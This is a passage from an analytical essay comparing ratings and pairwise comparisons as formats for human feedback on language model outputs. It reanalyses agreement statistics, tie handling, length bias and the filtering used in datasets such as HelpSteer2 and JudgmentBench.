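The painting and chatbot experiments come closest to a direct test, but they treat ties differently. Suppose Priya rates two answers 4 and 4, while Tom rates them 3 and 4. Priya's ratings imply a tie, while Tom's imply a preference for the second answer. Fleiss' kappa, which Zhao and colleagues used, counts this as complete disagreement, the same as if Priya had preferred the first answer. The weighted kappa that Dsouza and Kovatchev used counts it as partial agreement.

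Ratings on a short scale produce many ties. An expert who spreads five scores as evenly as possible over 50 paintings leaves 225 of the 1,225 pairs tied, or 18%. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts, and an expert at 81% would leave about a third of the pairs tied. Preferences induced from ratings can't restore distinctions that the expert never recorded. In the direct comparisons, the experts called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time.

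The same calculation can be done without partial credit, using Dsouza and Kovatchev's strict agreement rates of 59% for comparisons and 54% for induced preferences. Students making comparisons chose the first answer 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so chance agreement was 36% and unweighted kappa was 0.36. Kappa for the induced preferences depends on how many were ties. If the rest divided between the two answers as they did in the comparisons, kappa is between 0.28 and 0.31 for any share of ties from 20% to 30%.

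These results are almost the same as the 0.37 and 0.31 for the paintings, so both experiments show a modest advantage for comparisons on a strict count. The advantage nearly disappears in the chatbot experiment when ties earn partial credit, because the students' comparisons also produced more outright contradictions (19% of pairs, against 14% for induced preferences). Comparing seems to have produced fewer ties without making people who had a preference more likely to choose the same item.

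The relevant count depends on how the developer handles ties. If the developer keeps only the pairs that neither student judged a tie, agreement is about 72% for the comparisons. For the ratings it is between 74% and 78%, under the same assumptions about ties. Discarding ties favors the ratings somewhat, because a student who can't separate two answers is likely to score them equally, which removes many of the hardest pairs.

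The paintings show a hint of the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely any two experts' rankings matched, using two kinds of rank correlation. Spearman's, which uses the rank positions, averaged 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of paintings two rankings put in the same order, averaged 0.552 for comparisons and 0.532 for ratings. The most common version of tau adjusts for ties, which may be why the gap between comparisons and ratings is much smaller on that measure.

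The translation experiment also fits this explanation, because scores built from error marks rarely tie. The two translations tied on about 7% of passages when translators marked errors in each one separately, and on 16% to 19% when translators only chose between them. With few ties in the ratings, only choosing raised alpha by just 0.006 for English-German and 0.020 for Chinese-English.

Minni and colleagues took a third approach and dropped every induced preference that was a tie. The effect can be counted from the 80 ratings they published. Eight people rated ten captions, which gives 28 pairs of evaluators and 45 pairs of captions, or 1,260 cases in which two evaluators could agree. In 550 of these (44%), at least one of the two evaluators had given both captions the same rating. One person rated seven captions 1 and the other three 5, which left 24 of the 45 pairs tied.

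On the 710 cases that remain, evaluators agreed 86% of the time. The paper reports 85% because it averages over pairs of evaluators. Agreement falls to 60% if a tie counts as its own verdict, and rises to 92% if a tie counts as compatible with any verdict. On the two comparison tasks, which didn't allow ties, evaluators agreed 95% and 90% of the time. Agreement on the ratings can therefore be far lower than on either comparison task or fall between the two, depending only on how ties are counted.

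### Many comparisons against one rating

The largest advantage for comparisons in PPaint comes from the least fair test. Zhao and colleagues ranked an expert's paintings from comparisons using Elo, a system from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each contest, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. With 612 pairs and 50 paintings, each painting was compared about 24 times but rated only once for each quality. As in essay marking, the extra judgements alone would make a ranking steadier, even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating.

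Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the format because, they say, control analyses equalise the number of judgements and the number of experts. The first analysis, which uses induced preferences, includes 612 verdicts per expert for each format. But the induced verdicts all derive from the same 50 scores, so the experts still made about 12 times as many judgements when comparing as when rating.

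The second analysis draws smaller panels from the five experts and correlates each panel's ranking with the ranking from all five. The correlation with the full panel was 0.860 for one expert's comparisons and 0.791 for one expert's ratings. Both figures use one expert, but the comparison ranking is again based on 612 judgements and the rating ranking on 50. The kappas of 0.373 and 0.306 are a better measure of agreement on single judgements, because calculating them doesn't involve combining an expert's comparisons into a ranking.

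The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about seven. Three experts' ratings together correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's, which is better than one expert's comparisons and took about a fifth of the time. That correlation is somewhat inflated because three experts make up most of the panel. But the experiment didn't test ratings given as much time as the comparisons, and averaging several rounds of scores from each expert might have closed much of the gap in W.

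### What side-by-side reading adds for translators

Song and colleagues showed translators translations side by side, both with and without asking them to mark errors, so they can separate the effect of seeing translations together from the effect of marking errors, which other experiments combine. In the English-German results, marking errors side by side raised alpha by about 0.125, roughly 20 times the gain from choosing between translations without marking errors.

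They attribute part of the gain to mistakes that two translations share. If both contain the same wrong phrase and the translator marks it in only one, the scores will differ for no good reason. Translators treated a shared error the same way in 27% of cases when they marked Chinese-English translations one at a time, and in 68% when they marked them side by side. For English-German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Simply choosing the better translation doesn't allow this check for consistency, because the translator never has to identify the errors.

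Marking also became more consistent between translations that the translators had never seen together, rising from 27% to 47% for Chinese-English and from 46% to 64% for English-German. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' own standards. Practice is another possible explanation, because the translators did the single marking in 2023 and both side-by-side formats in 2024, when they had more experience and had already seen the material once. Practice could explain some of the gain over single marking, but it can't easily explain why side-by-side marking did so much better than choosing, which the translators did in the same year.

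Text length also matters. Song and colleagues divided the passages into three groups by length and calculated alpha for each. The table gives the values for the shortest and longest groups.

| Passages | Average words | Marked singly | Marked side by side | Chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, shortest | 13 | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Chinese-English, longest | 53 | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
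| English-German, shortest | 11 | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
| English-German, longest | 129 | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

Choosing did clearly better than single marking for the shortest passages in both languages, but worse for the longest English-German passages. This fits the earlier point that long texts can make comparisons noisier. The individual English-German figures are uncertain because each group has only about 35 passages, but the pattern matters for chatbots, whose answers are often much longer than 129 words.

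### Expertise, vague criteria and close pairs

Expertise doesn't explain when comparing helps, since the painting experts gained from it but the professional translators gained almost nothing from only choosing between items. Song and colleagues say that even the side-by-side formats did not significantly raise agreement among experts, and suggest that crowdworkers might benefit more.

Vague criteria are a more promising explanation, at least for the paintings. Zhao and colleagues report that Kendall's W was higher for comparisons than for ratings on all five qualities, by 0.275 for overall quality, 0.258 for artistic conception, 0.206 for composition, 0.194 for brush technique and 0.181 for colour. They argue that the vaguer a criterion is, the harder it is to place a painting on a scale and the more a comparison helps. But these gaps average 0.22, more than twice the headline gap of 0.10,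 because the researchers calculated them against a different reference. At most, the order of the five qualities is informative, and each gap is an average of only three groups of experts.

Vagueness alone doesn't explain how much comparison helps, since the students did not gain the most even though nobody had told them what "quality" meant. The two results may differ because there are different kinds of vagueness. Experts trained in the same tradition may be unsure where a 4 for artistic conception begins but still agree on which of two paintings has more of it. Two students may have been judging different things, one looking for a helpful answer and the other for a safe one. A comparison would help with the first problem but not the second. This is a guess, because none of these experiments gave the same people both vague and precise instructions.

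The painting experts seem to have had steady views. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert during the comparisons, and experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other on somewhere between 63% and 70% of comparisons, a range inferred from how often all five, or four of the five, gave the same verdict. Some of the disagreement between experts therefore probably reflects legitimate differences in judgment, though the repeats came within the same phase of work and experts may have remembered some of their answers.

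How close two captions are in score affects how much people agree about them. In Minni and colleagues' two comparison tasks, the paired captions' scores in the original dataset differed by an average of 2.57 points across images and 1.16 within one image. Raw agreement was 95% in the first task and 90% in the second, but that difference rests on very little data, since evaluators departed from the majority in two of 80 choices in the first task and four of 80 in the second. The ten captions that people rated differ by an average of 1.39 points, so they were harder to tell apart than the pairs compared across images, and the kappa of 0.85 partly reflects easy questions.

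It is less clear that how close items are in quality changes which format does better. The earlier calculation from Thurstone's law predicts that comparing helps most when the gap in quality is moderate. PPaint fits that prediction, because the researchers deliberately chose good, medium and poor paintings. Song and colleagues paired translation systems chosen for their similar quality, and found low agreement in every format and little gain from comparing. But the two experiments also differ in subject, length of material and scoring method. Within the translation experiment, the similarity of the two texts had no consistent effect on which format produced more agreement.

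### Whether the same items cause disagreement in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether people disagree about the same items in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if two students were at least three points apart on it, which applied to about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the preferences that included a strength. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets, measured as the harmonic mean of the share of each set that also appeared in the other, was 0.25. How much students disagreed on an item in one format was only weakly correlated with how much they disagreed on it in the other (0.2).

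They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item, and that very few items are ambiguous in every format. The first conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11, so the observed 0.25 is low but about twice what chance would produce. With only two students per item, which items count as disputed also depends partly on chance, and another two students working in the same format might have disputed a rather different set. Measuring how much of the low overlap comes from changing the format would require a second round of labels in the same format.

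The students' inconsistency suggests a lot of noise in their judgments. A student's comparisons matched the preferences implied by that student's own ratings on only 60% of pairs, while two different students' comparisons matched on 59%. Weighted kappa shows a larger gap, at 0.50 within a student and 0.40 between students, but students who changed format still often changed their verdict. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure related but different things. They may be right, though inattentive students would produce the same result.

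Combining the formats didn't resolve the disagreements either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev treated each pair's two comparisons and two induced preferences as four labels, Krippendorff's alpha for the direction of preference stayed at 0.40. On the disputed items it rose from strongly negative to about −0.2, so there was still no agreed answer. They judge that adding the second format would have much the same effect as discarding those items.

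### The effect of page layout

Agreement can also change when evaluators still make comparisons but use a different interface. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) describe an early pilot with six trained evaluators who had judged article summaries for at least six months. In the old interface, the evaluators picked the best of five summaries. The new one had more readable text and let them highlight every occurrence of a selected word in the article and summaries. Average kappa for the best summary fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one.

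The layout was only one of several changes in the new interface. Evaluators ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked instead of picking one, which took more thought. They were also new to the interface, and average kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Gooding and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much of the drop came from the layout and how much from the task. They also couldn't rely on what the evaluators told them, since all six called the highlighting useful but one never used it.

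Even so, a drop of 0.13 is about twice the gap in kappa between comparing and rating in PPaint. Matched experiments can have the same problem, because each format needs its own screen, and part of any gap between formats may come from details of those screens. In PPaint, the experts had to look at a painting for at least five seconds before scoring it, and at a pair for at least ten seconds before comparing it.

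## Whether the judgement people agree on is the right one

Two evaluators who agree may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these cases, because they only measure whether answers match. Researchers use a separate term, validity, for whether the answers reflect the quality the developer wants to measure. For example, evaluators who always chose the longer answer would agree perfectly, and a model trained on their choices would learn to write at length.

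A less noisy format can make this problem worse. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by half a unit, where a unit is the noise in one comparison. Length impresses every evaluator and adds 1.5 units to the long answer's appeal, so the long answer seems better by one unit. Under the assumptions of the earlier Thurstone calculation, 84% of evaluators choose the long answer in a comparison, and two evaluators agree 73% of the time. If they score the answers separately, the extra noise reduces the share who favour the long answer to 76% and agreement to 64%. Comparing the answers instead of scoring them separately raises agreement by about ten percentage points but lowers the share of correct judgements from 24% to 16%.

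Testing validity requires a standard that doesn't come from the evaluators. Most writing has no correct answer, unlike a maths problem. Yang and colleagues point out that even winning a case is a poor standard for judging a legal brief, because the result also depends on the facts and the judge. They instead had a language model write outputs at three intended levels of quality, then tested which feedback format recovered the intended order.

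### Lawyers using comparisons and rubrics

Their dataset, JudgmentBench, has 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting questions for potential jurors. The researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task at each level.

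Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either compared the three possible pairs or scored all three outputs against a rubric. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for specific content and deductions for faults such as invented facts. Each lawyer alternated between the two formats but never used both on the same task.

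| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the better output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first two rows describe the same judgements, but the gap looks far larger in the first because it pools them. To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three quality levels. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison independently favours the better level 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 91% of pairs in the intended order.

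Pooling improves the rubrics' accuracy much less because it starts so close to 50%. Seventeen independent votes that are each right 54.2% of the time produce a correct majority only about 64% of the time. The average rubric scores put 57% of pairs in the intended order, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The correlation also magnifies small differences because there are only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

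The correlation of 0.908 therefore depends on the size of the panel, as in essay marking, and would approach 1 with enough lawyers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a similar effect in model rankings, where two groups of evaluators disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked six models identically. The same amount of disagreement would have had a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models.

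The rubrics may have done poorly because they rarely distinguished between the outputs. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate outputs on individual criteria, the two scored the same in 75.4% of cases. The excellent output scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%. Removing the deductions made little difference. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of these concerned completeness. A different set of rubrics might have done better.

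The intended order is open to question because it assumes that the model wrote better work when the prompt asked for it. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred the higher level in 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good outputs and 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. But the most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, followed the intended order least, in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. These two groups contain only seven and three lawyers respectively. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, less impressed by polish, or looking for something the prompt had not asked for.

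JudgmentBench can't show which format produces more agreement on the same items, because each output had 50 versions and lawyers rarely saw the same text. The rubrics had 206 overlapping items, with agreement of 0.442, which the paper describes as moderate. The comparisons had only three, too few to calculate a useful figure.

The researchers could still measure whether lawyers comparing different versions preferred the same quality level. Two lawyers did so 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each independently favoured the better level 66.9% of the time. The 55.3% can't be compared directly with 0.442, but a pooled ranking can be valid even with pairwise agreement this low. The rubric scores had moderate agreement on identical texts but hardly recovered the intended order.

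### Making the weaker output longer

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the better output was also the longer one. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers might therefore have preferred the better outputs partly because they were longer.

They clearly didn't choose by length alone, since that would have produced a success rate of 99.3% rather than 66.9%. Their success rate was also similar in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences in length (64.0%) and the quarter with the largest (65.7%). But they could still have been responding to which output was longer, regardless of how much longer it was.

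Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept each excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the new version was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

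The researchers estimated how much of the original preference was associated with length using a simple model:

preference before = 50% + Q + L

preference after = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage of being longer, and Q is the advantage from everything else. The model is called symmetric because it assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that Q stays the same after the rewrite. Solving the equations gives

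L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 percentage points

On these assumptions, the excellent output would win 57% of comparisons if length favoured neither side. About 66% of its original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8% to 56.5% for the remaining share.

This calculation can't separate a bias towards length from real quality, because the longer version may contain more useful analysis. Suppose the lawyers didn't care about length and preferred whichever output covered more of the legal issues. The excellent output would win at first, then lose some support when the weaker output was lengthened to cover more issues. The calculation would still give a length effect of 13.3 points. The rewrite may also have changed the weaker output in other ways, so Q may not have stayed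 the same.

A cleaner test is to add words without adding content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with language models as judges, padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A judge who only likes length will prefer the padded answer, while a judge of quality will prefer the original or call a tie. Both will prefer a complete answer to one cut short. Three of the five models leaned towards the padded answers, although they picked the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. Claude leaned slightly against padding. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test on the lawyers in their study.

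Rubrics don't necessarily remove the influence of length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models judged answers to medical questions. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the rubric score. Here, too, the longer answers may have been better.

People's preference for longer answers also varies by language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that evaluators chose the longer response most often in Hindi, where they chose it in 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. A correction for length based on one group of evaluators may therefore not suit another.

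### When ratings and comparisons conflict

In an older study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons give the same verdict. They collected both kinds of feedback on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers combined the judgements of three workers per item and inferred preferences from the ratings.

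They write that the two formats conflicted in 58% of cases judged by humans and 59.4% of those judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, but their tables show these figures the other way round. The table for human evaluators follows.

| Verdict from ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
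| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts were between a tie in one format and a preference in the other, which occurred in 45% of all pairs. The two formats produced opposite preferences in about 14%. Among pairs where neither format produced a tie, the preferences matched about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the remaining conflict arises because different people did the rating and the comparing. A separate check suggests how much they would have disagreed anyway. A fourth worker's comparisons agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule gives 63% agreement between the formats in the table. Combined verdicts should be steadier than one worker's choices, so the format may still have had some effect, but the headline figure greatly overstates it.

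Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate both answers side by side. The preferences from these ratings conflicted with those from the separate ratings in 58% of cases. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people consider different qualities when they see two answers together. That may be true, but they don't report a control in which new workers repeat the separate ratings, so noise could explain much of the conflict. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students used both formats, and their verdicts in one matched their own verdicts in the other on 60% of pairs.

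The evidence about which qualities people considered comes from written explanations for 50 pairs of answers. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* describes a case in which people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing, while the example in the paper shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer followed the instructions. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the denser one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers gave the denser one an average of about 2 and the other about 4, mostly because the denser one broke more rules.

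In another example, people making comparisons looked for differences between two decent answers, while people giving ratings explained why each was good. This suggests that comparisons draw attention to contrasts and ratings to whether an answer does what was asked. A handful of examples can't establish a general rule or show that one format consistently favours density. Length had no visible effect in this experiment, since the preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words.

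### When the test uses the same format as the training

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. There was too little human feedback for this, so they used feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected one. Human evaluators judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model.

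When the evaluators compared answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When the evaluators rated answers instead, selecting answers with the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5.0 points, and selecting them with the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3.

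The two reward models did about equally well when people rated the answers, since a gap of 0.7 points is too small to mean much with 553 prompts. Training on comparisons appeared to improve the answers by 11.2 points when people compared them but by only 4.3 when people rated them. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate the improvement users would notice when reading one answer at a time.

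One reward model had also been trained to predict scores and the other to predict choices. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and trained both models to predict choices. Each model still did better than the other when tested in the format its training feedback came from. The comparison-trained model led 47.3% to 45% in comparisons, and the ratings-trained model led 46% to 42% in ratings.

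### Later evidence from AI judges

This advantage for the matching format doesn't seem to have been replicated with human evaluators. The closest later studies use language models as judges, so they can only suggest what to test in people.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The rewriting instructions prohibited any change to the facts. Averaged over four judge models, the rewriting changed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly and 9% when it scored them separately.

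They also tested answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When scoring each answer separately, the models gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When one answer broke the instructions, the models could identify the better one in both formats. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons but hardly affected the scores. The coarseness of the scale could explain some of the tied scores, but not this difference.

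Judges can also pick a winner when two answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers out of ten, and the scores within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when asked to compare the answers, and their choices often changed when the question was repeated.

JudgmentBench seems to contradict these results. All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the better output 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when using a rubric. But the better outputs in JudgmentBench were also longer, whereas Tripathi and colleagues gave the appealing style to answers that were equally good or worse. If comparisons make judges respond more strongly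 to cues like length and style, comparisons will appear more accurate in JudgmentBench and less accurate in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. The scoring methods also differed, since JudgmentBench used a detailed rubric and Tripathi and colleagues used one overall score.

### Three explanations for higher agreement

If a format raises agreement by reducing noise, each evaluator should also judge more consistently when repeating the task. Individual judgements, not only the pooled ranking, should move closer to an outside standard.

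A shared bias can also make people more consistent, so a retest won't reveal it. To detect it, a developer has to change the suspected cue while keeping the content the same, for example by padding an answer or making its tone more confident. This works only for cues someone has thought to test.

The evaluators may also be answering a narrower question. Two lawyers can agree on whether a memo contains the points listed in a rubric without agreeing on whether its advice is sound. Comparisons narrow the question too. In the fill-in-the-blank example, evaluators had to pick a winner or call a tie, even though neither answer had done the task. Developers can check for this by asking the people who will use the answers whether they would accept them, and measuring how well the narrower judgements predict those decisions.

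## Agreement and disagreement in datasets collected to train language models

Most of the experiments so far were small, and researchers ran them to study disagreement. Developers who collect feedback for training employ hundreds or thousands of evaluators, and they often publish an agreement figure as evidence of quality. Those reported as quadratic weighted kappa range from 0.27 to 0.89. Feedback format explains little of that range. The highest figures come from projects that removed many disagreements before calculating agreement.

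### Published figures

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, one of the first sets of comparisons for general chatbots, in April 2022. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rate the dataset's quality as poor in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, partly because its answers came from a few weak models and there were limited checks on its evaluators' work. Later projects screened and trained their evaluators more carefully, which should raise agreement in any feedback format.

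Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, had 18 researchers and students evaluate Tulu, a family of open chatbot models. On a single screen, an evaluator judged whether each of two answers was acceptable, then chose the more helpful one or called a tie. Two evaluators judged each of 119 examples. Agreement was 0.84 for accepting or rejecting an answer and 0.72 for the comparisons, where a tie called by only one evaluator counted as half an agreement.

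People who accept most answers will often agree by chance, so this is weaker evidence against comparisons than it looks, even though the same people judged the same answers. If these evaluators accepted 70% of answers, chance agreement would be 58%, and agreement beyond chance would be 0.62. If they accepted 90%, chance agreement would be 82%, and agreement beyond chance would be only 0.11. For the comparisons, agreement beyond chance would be about 0.42 if a fifth of the verdicts were ties and the rest divided evenly. On that assumption, comparisons would have the higher agreement beyond chance once evaluators accept more than about 83% of answers.

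*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average kappa of 0.38 and raw agreement of 67.4% from the human evaluation of a multilingual chatbot.

The largest series of published figures comes from the chip company NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 evaluators in the United States rated chatbot answers on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later added comparisons that evaluators had made alongside those ratings. After rating both answers to a prompt, each evaluator chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Evaluators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, uses the same comparison scale for more than 40,000 pairs of answers.

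*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds two figures, one for MultiPref and one for preferences derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four evaluators who could call a tie.

| Dataset | Format | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu evaluation | Accept or reject | Raw | 0.84 |
| Tulu evaluation | Comparison | Raw, half credit for ties | 0.72 |
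| Aya evaluation | Human evaluation | Average kappa | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2, first ratings | Rating of helpfulness | Weighted kappa | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Induced preference | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | Comparison with strength | Weighted kappa | 0.489 |
| MultiPref | Comparison with strength | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Comparison with strength | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

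The preferences induced from HelpSteer2's ratings had higher agreement (0.389) than MultiPref's comparisons (0.268) but lower agreement than HelpSteer2-Preference's comparisons (0.489), so these figures could be used to support either format. The difference between HelpSteer2 and MultiPref is almost worthless as evidence about format, because the two projects used different people, prompts and answers. MultiPref also included prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which are likely to cause disagreement about when a chatbot should refuse.

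The second pairing is better, since both figures come from the same project and largely the same pairs of answers. It also fits the modest advantage for comparisons in the painting experiment. But the evaluators had just rated both answers when they compared them, so the comparisons aren't independent of the ratings. The comparisons also offered six options and no tie, while induced preferences include ties. Measuring the effect of format requires varying only the format, which none of these projects set out to do.

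The figures also don't show that evaluators have come to agree more over time. The painting experts in the 2026 experiment reached a kappa of 0.37 on their unfiltered comparisons, about the same as Aya's evaluators two years earlier. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 is far higher, but it was calculated only from the judgements that remained after filtering.

### What filtering removes

For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, weighted kappa rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after a series of improvements, and then to 0.791. The researchers and their contractor clarified the guidelines for awkward cases. They also recruited up to five evaluators per answer and kept the three ratings that agreed most, and the contractor removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness ratings still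 differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of the ratings.

Some of that increase may be real, since a clear rule should help evaluators agree if they don't know whether to judge an answer alone or in light of the earlier conversation. But keeping only the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement even if nobody's judgement improves, and the increase from 0.465 to 0.706 followed both changes.

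HelpSteer2-Preference gives a clearer view because it reports kappa after separate filters. The researchers coded each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They then processed each pair as follows:

1. They kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded any others.
2. They dropped the pair if those three scores spanned more than two points.
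3. They averaged the three scores and rounded the result. If it came to 0, they left the pair out of training.

Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw scores, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. The table shows how the rules apply to three pairs. The scores for the first two pairs are examples from the paper, and those for the third are invented.

| Scores | Three kept | Span | Outcome |
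|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped as too widely split |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average rounds to 0, so left out of training |
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Kept, with the second answer recorded as better |

In the first case, four people are evenly divided. The first step discards the −3 because −1, 2 and 3 are the three scores closest together, which leaves a two-to-one majority for the second answer. The second step then removes the pair because the remaining scores still span four points.

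The third case is more troubling because the pair stays in the data. Two of the five evaluators clearly preferred the first answer, but the record now includes only the preferences of the three who chose the second. A reward model would therefore be trained on this pair as if all the evaluators had agreed.

Under these rules, the three kept evaluators never disagree about which answer is better in any pair used for training, only about how much better it is. After the second step, they can favour different answers only if each gave a −1 or a 1. Any mixture of these scores averages to −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the third step removes the pair.

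A high kappa is then almost guaranteed. Suppose three evaluators ignore the answers and choose among the six scores at random. Of the 216 possible sets of scores, only the 54 in which all three favour the same answer survive the filters. In those sets, the average squared gap between two evaluators is 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two scores drawn from different sets, so weighted kappa is

1 − (4/3) / (28/3) = 0.86

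The real evaluators reached 0.878. If the near-ties stay in, the random evaluators get 0.83 and the real ones got 0.843.

The real evaluators had a raw kappa of 0.489, and about 70% of their pairs passed the filters. Three random evaluators would have a raw kappa of 0, and 25% of their pairs would pass. Both figures clearly separate the real evaluators from random ones, while the filtered kappa hardly distinguishes them.

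### Errors and minority views

The filters use only scores, so they treat a careless evaluator and a thoughtful dissenter alike. If four people give −3, 2, 2 and 3, the −3 may come from someone who confused the two answers, or from the only evaluator who noticed that the second answer was condescending. NVIDIA's evaluators wrote short justifications for their choices, so a reader could sometimes tell these cases apart, but the scoring rules don't use the justifications.

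The researchers know that some of the disagreement they remove is legitimate. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose a two-point threshold for ratings partly because people can differ through individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Wang, Zeng and colleagues discard any pair with wide disagreement, which they say may mean that the task was "overly subjective" or that evaluators missed something important.

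Dataset builders have a practical reason to filter out examples that annotators disagree on, because a reward model learns little from contradictory labels. The same base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after training on HelpSteer2, but 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 also had better answers and more varied prompts, so filtering can't explain the whole gain. RewardBench also marks one answer in each pair as correct, so it can't detect whether a reward model has lost a minority view.

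HelpSteer3-Preference follows almost the same procedure. It discards any pair that any evaluator called invalid, keeps the three closest scores, and drops pairs in which those scores span more than two points. It publishes the near-ties but leaves them out of reward model training. Researchers can therefore study some mild disagreement, but wide disagreements have been removed from the processed data.

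The paper's headline kappa of 0.890 includes near-ties. The paper compares this with 0.878 for 9,125 pairs from the earlier dataset, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report 0.878 for the 7,118 pairs that remain after near-ties are removed. With near-ties included, the earlier dataset's kappa appears to be 0.843.

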